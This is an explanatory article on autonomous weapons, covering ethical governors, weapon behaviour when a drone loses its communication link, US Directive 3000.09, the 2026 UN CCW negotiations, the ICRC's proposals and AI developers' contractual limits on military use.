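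Imitation may still be useful. Junior officers learn partly by copying experienced ones, and a mahout that reliably refused the attacks its operators would have refused would save lives whether or not it was exercising judgement. Developers could test this fairly cheaply by running the mahout silently on missions with a working link and recording what it would have done. If operators refused 5% of attacks, 4,000 proposed attacks would give about 200 refusals to compare. Developers should then repeat the test in conditions the mahout wasn't trained on.

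Even a very accurate imitation of an operator wouldn't be a human decision, though. Feldman and colleagues write of a "semblance of human oversight", which is about right. An operator might also fairly object to being blamed for an attack that a copy of their habits had permitted.

### When the link half works

Links often degrade without failing completely. Because they carry traffic in two directions, the weapon may still send video after it stops receiving commands, or still receive commands after it stops sending video.

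| What still works | The crew's position | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | Can watch an attack but can't stop it | Treat the link as lost |
| Commands only | Can stop an attack but can't see the target | Accept orders to stop, but no new orders to fire |
| Both, with a long delay | Judges an old picture | Allow attacks only on fixed or slow targets |
| Both, on and off | Sees fragments of what is happening | Wait for a steady link before handing back control |

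The weapon can't detect by itself whether its video is reaching the crew. It needs a regular acknowledgement from the crew's equipment, and it should treat a missing acknowledgement as a loss of video. Drones in a swarm may also lose contact with each other. Feldman and colleagues warn that the drones might then attack each other or targets nobody had designated.

When the video is delayed by two seconds, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour is 28 metres from where it appears on the screen, and the crew's command takes more time to arrive. If each approval identified the video frame the crew was looking at, the weapon could reject an approval that was too old or compare that frame with the current scene.

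Handing control back can be as risky as taking it away, because a crew that reconnects after five minutes doesn't know what the weapon has done, what it is about to do or what has changed on the ground. If the weapon is three seconds from impact, the crew can't learn all that in time. A good design would give them a stop button immediately and the other controls only after they had seen a short summary and confirmed the target. If the weapon has already aborted, it shouldn't resume the attack merely because the signal has returned, since the scene may have changed after the attack was approved.

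The returning signal may also come from the enemy. Lee discusses quantum communications, a still-developing technology that reveals eavesdropping through changes in the signal's statistics. Because the weapon would need time to detect these changes, it might accept false information before it did. Lee therefore doubts that such a channel would be reliable enough for immediately confirming or refusing a strike. Lee still sees several reasons to keep a live link, including receiving intelligence updates and revised rules of engagement.

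Conventional encryption offers some protection against forged orders. A weapon can require a coded signature on every command, along with a time and a serial number so that an enemy can't record a genuine order to fire and send it again. If the weapon aborts whenever it loses its link, it could apply a lower standard to orders to stop, because an enemy who can jam the link gains little from forging one. If jamming wouldn't stop the weapon, a forged stop order would be worth much more to the enemy, and stop orders would need the same protection as orders to fire.

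### The enemy can choose the moment

An enemy with a jammer can choose when a weapon loses contact with its operators. Designers should therefore assume that an opponent will cut the link on purpose, at the worst time and place.

If the weapon aborts when it loses its link, jamming protects the target. The attackers lose the strike and perhaps the drone, but the enemy can't use the jammer to make the weapon kill anyone new, apart from people under falling wreckage. The enemy gains still less if the weapon finishes attacks on pre-selected targets, which is a strong practical argument for terminal guidance. Jamming before the pilot has chosen a target leaves the drone with nothing to attack, and jamming afterwards only stops anyone from calling off the attack.

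If a weapon searches for new targets after losing its link, the enemy has many more ways to exploit it. They could wait until a drone was over a crowded town and then cut the link, leaving the software to choose targets with civilians all around. They could also set up decoys, knowing that no human would look at them. An enemy who wanted to discredit the attackers might even hope for a massacre. The attackers couldn't just blame the jammer, because they would have decided in advance that the weapon should act autonomously without its link.

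In a safer design, losing the link would give the weapon no new permissions. A commander who wanted it to search alone would have to authorise that before launch, in written orders that named an area and a time limit. Outside those limits, the weapon would abort. It would also need a way to check its position without satellite navigation, or an enemy could feed it false coordinates and make a town appear to be inside the permitted area.

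### What the US directive says about lost communications

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, used to address link loss explicitly. The original 2012 version required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, it "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorised human had already selected them. This allowed the weapon to abort or finish a pre-selected attack, with or without a governor, but not to search for new targets.

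The version in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains no such clause. Under its nearest rule, which is more general, weapons that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander and operator intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A weapon without a link can't obtain input, so it has to stop when the rule applies. But losing the link doesn't trigger the rule if the weapon can still complete the attack within those limits.

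The current directive's definitions achieve much of what the old clause did. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, which covers terminal guidance. A piloted weapon with a mode for finding its own targets counts as autonomous. Senior officials generally must approve it before development and again before fielding, with exceptions mainly for defensive and non-lethal systems. So the directive permits all four options, but the last usually needs extra approval.

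The change still matters, because the 2012 clause specified what the weapon must not do when the link failed, while the current definition depends on what someone intended the weapon to do. If a jammed drone's tracker switched to a different truck, the strike would now be an unintended engagement. The directive lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure and calls for designers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels".

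Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a related deletion. The 2012 text required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 text drops those words. An unnamed official said at a briefing that they were removed for technical accuracy. The deletion probably matters less than it seems, because the 2023 text still requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the danger of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

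It is harder to say when an operator has selected a target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

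The answer should probably depend on whether the drones kept track of the tanks. If a drone followed a tank as it left the formation, it is still attacking something a human chose. If it finds a tank behind a barn a kilometre away, its only evidence is that the object looks like a tank, and the directive excludes general classes like that. In the second case, the weapon has moved from the third row of the worked example's table to the fourth, and it needs a much better governor.

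According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including one that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. No new text seems to have appeared by early December. The department could use the update to restore the 2012 clause, which would again rule out a piloted weapon that starts choosing its own targets when someone jams its link.

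## What the law and military rules require

No treaty seems to mention ethical governors. The laws of war bind the people who plan and order attacks, whatever weapon they use, so a governor matters legally only if it helps those people meet their duties. States agree that these laws cover autonomous weapons, but binding standards specific to them are "virtually non-existent", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

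Of the existing rules, the duty to take feasible precautions comes closest to requiring an embedded check, and it applies to piloted weapons too. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, American commanders had the no-strike database loaded onto aircraft before flight. Once an air force has a cheap location check that works, a commander who leaves it off a drone may struggle to argue that the crew did everything feasible to verify the target. But feasibility depends on the circumstances, and the law doesn't require armies to buy the best equipment available. The duty therefore favours simple checks but doesn't clearly require them, nor does it require a person to approve each shot.

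### Reviewing a weapon that depends on its governor

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol, though the US reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state does its own review and doesn't have to publish it, so outsiders rarely learn what the reviewers tested.

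Article 36 requires neither a governor nor a human decision about each attack, but a weapon might pass its review only because it has a governor. Suppose a navy submits an underwater vehicle that recognises large warships well but sometimes mistakes a ferry for one. It might be lawful without a governor in a closed zone with no ferries, but near a port it might be lawful only if a governor reliably blocked attacks on anything that could be a ferry. The reviewer would then have to treat the governor as part of the weapon.

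Reviewing the vehicle means testing its sensors, targeting software and governor together. The reviewer would also need to know what the vehicle does if the governor crashes. If it can still fire, its lawfulness depends on a program that might not be running. The approval should state where the vehicle may operate, since a test in the open ocean provides little evidence of how it would behave in a harbour.

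Software updates make this harder. In Ronald Arkin's design, each prohibition has an on/off switch, so a small edit could turn a lawful weapon into an unlawful one. The *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating text from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), would have states review later changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Switching off the rule about hospitals would surely count, but loading the boundaries of a new kill zone probably wouldn't, provided the reviewer had approved the limits within which officers could draw them.

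### The American standard

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 still seems to be in force. Donald Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the deadline for it has passed. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting. Trump also told the armed forces in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

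The directive's main rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". American officials have long said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target before launch may therefore satisfy the rule, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon fires.

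This resembles the Naval Postgraduate School's idea of written orders more than Arkin's governor. The directive requires human judgement but not a human decision about each attack. It doesn't require an embedded check either. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements, though, and a governor would be one way to do that.

Most new autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether to approve development, and a slightly different group decides whether to approve fielding. Both groups check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that there are plans for realistic testing, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal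 review.

A governor doesn't exempt a weapon from the senior review, but it might help the weapon pass, because the officials could count it as evidence that the weapon will stay within its limits. An embedded veto on a piloted missile wouldn't trigger the review, since the missile still attacks only what a person selected.

### What the UN text would require

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The December 2025 rolling text shows in detail what many of them had in mind. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure mainly by:

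- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission
- making sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself

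Sean Welsh's submerged vehicle could meet all of these conditions. Nobody could switch it off from a distance, but a timer could deactivate it. None of the conditions requires a governor, though a governor could enforce the limits on area and targets. The third condition would rule out Nyagudi Musandu's weapon that learns during a mission whom it may attack. Read literally, it might also rule out Arkin's ethical adaptor, which disables weapons by itself as the robot's "guilt" rises, though probably nobody intended that.

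The text also addresses advisors indirectly, by calling on states to take measures against automation bias and provide interfaces people can understand. But most of these provisions use "should", and the whole text was provisional.

The experts cut their final report heavily before adopting it by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Tan's summary, American and Russian diplomats pushed on the last day to delete requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably, that their users consider ethics, and that humans review AI-identified targets before a strike. The UN had turned off its cameras, and outside observers had left. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

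The deleted requirement for human review would have come closest to demanding a human decision. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that a general requirement for control and human judgement remained. Tan's summary doesn't include the limits on targets, duration and area among its examples of deletions. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced out important paragraphs at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate a treaty from the remaining text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

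According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, In den Bosch, the chair, also said for the record that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A piloted drone that could find its own targets after losing its link would therefore seem to count as autonomous even while someone was flying it. A drone that could only finish an attack on a particular formation its crew had identified apparently wouldn't.

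States that accept the words "human judgement and control" disagree about what they require. In the same transcript, Türkiye accepted them only on the understanding that they create no new legal standard and don't demand constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also insisted that weapons may act by themselves within limits a person has already authorised. That reading would permit most of the weapons Arkin designed his governor for.

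### The November 2026 review conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) holds a review conference every five years. The latest met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on AI weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft mandate from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer for a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of two years. A clear majority supported the draft early in the week.

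But the CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording became weaker overnight. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The experts will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

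States will decide whether that instrument is legally binding only after drafting ends, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). As of December 2026, the UN talks have therefore produced no binding rule on governors or human control.

The main positions were:

| Government or group | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a binding protocol |
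| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms instead of immediate treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own forms of human control |
| Türkiye | The experts' work shouldn't lead to a binding treaty |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that can command broad support |
| China | A mandate acceptable to all, within the CCW |

Russia also argued in September that autonomous weapons have big advantages for complying with the laws of war. Arkin hopes for the same advantages, but he wants engineers to build restraint into the weapons, while Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions.

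JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. They could probably agree on one faster without the CCW's consensus rule, but it wouldn't bind countries that refused to join, which might include those whose armies have the most advanced weapons.

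### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that goes well beyond the experts' text. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. It also proposes restricting the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships.

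The ICRC explains the second restriction with the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning but no longer one by the time the weapon strikes. A warship's status rarely changes this way, though its crew can still surrender.

These rules would ban an anti-personnel weapon "in all circumstances", however well its governor recognised raised hands. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons. A good governor would address the first concern much better than the second, since a new owner could remove the governor.

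Welsh's vehicle would be more acceptable because warships are on the ICRC's list of acceptable targets. A navy could use such a vehicle against them within the text's other limits. The vehicle would still need "meaningful human control", which the ICRC called for again when it expressed regret at the outcome in Geneva (ICRC 2026). The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC 2026).

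### Limits set by AI developers

A supplier's contract can be stricter than the law. Anthropic supplied its language model Claude to the Pentagon but refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that the guardrails such weapons need didn't exist yet. He accepted that these weapons might prove critical for national defence and said Anthropic had offered to work on making them more reliable.

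The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department didn't want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but wouldn't accept a company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors, and the company sued.

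Both sides said they didn't want Claude running weapons alone in 2026, so they disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country fights. But allowing "every lawful use" sets no limit beyond the law, which doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Amodei's objection also depends on guardrails being missing, and a thoroughly tested governor might be one of those guardrails.

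OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. OpenAI says the agreement bars the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends partly on Directive 3000.09, and relaxing the directive could also relax the limit. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud. This is a more practical barrier, because a weapon that has lost its link can't use a model in a data centre.

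### Can a governor replace human control?

| Rule | Whom it binds | Requires an embedded check? | Requires a human decision about each attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible precautions | All parties to a conflict | Perhaps, if a suitable one is available | No |
| Article 36 | States that joined the protocol | Only if the weapon would be unlawful without one | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US military | No | No, but it requires appropriate human judgement |
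| UN experts' report | Nobody | No | No, but it calls for control and human judgement |
| ICRC proposals | Nobody | No | No, but they would ban weapons that target people |

No binding rule treats a governor as a substitute for human control. The rolling text restates the principle that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". An officer can use a governor to help meet those obligations but can't transfer them to it.

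In practice, a governor could still take over much of an operator's work. None of these rules requires a person to approve each attack, so a state could use a governor's test results to pass an Article 36 review and then deploy the weapon without an operator. The commander who launched it would remain responsible, and a human would have exercised judgement beforehand, but the governor might be the only check on whether the attack was lawful at the moment it happened.
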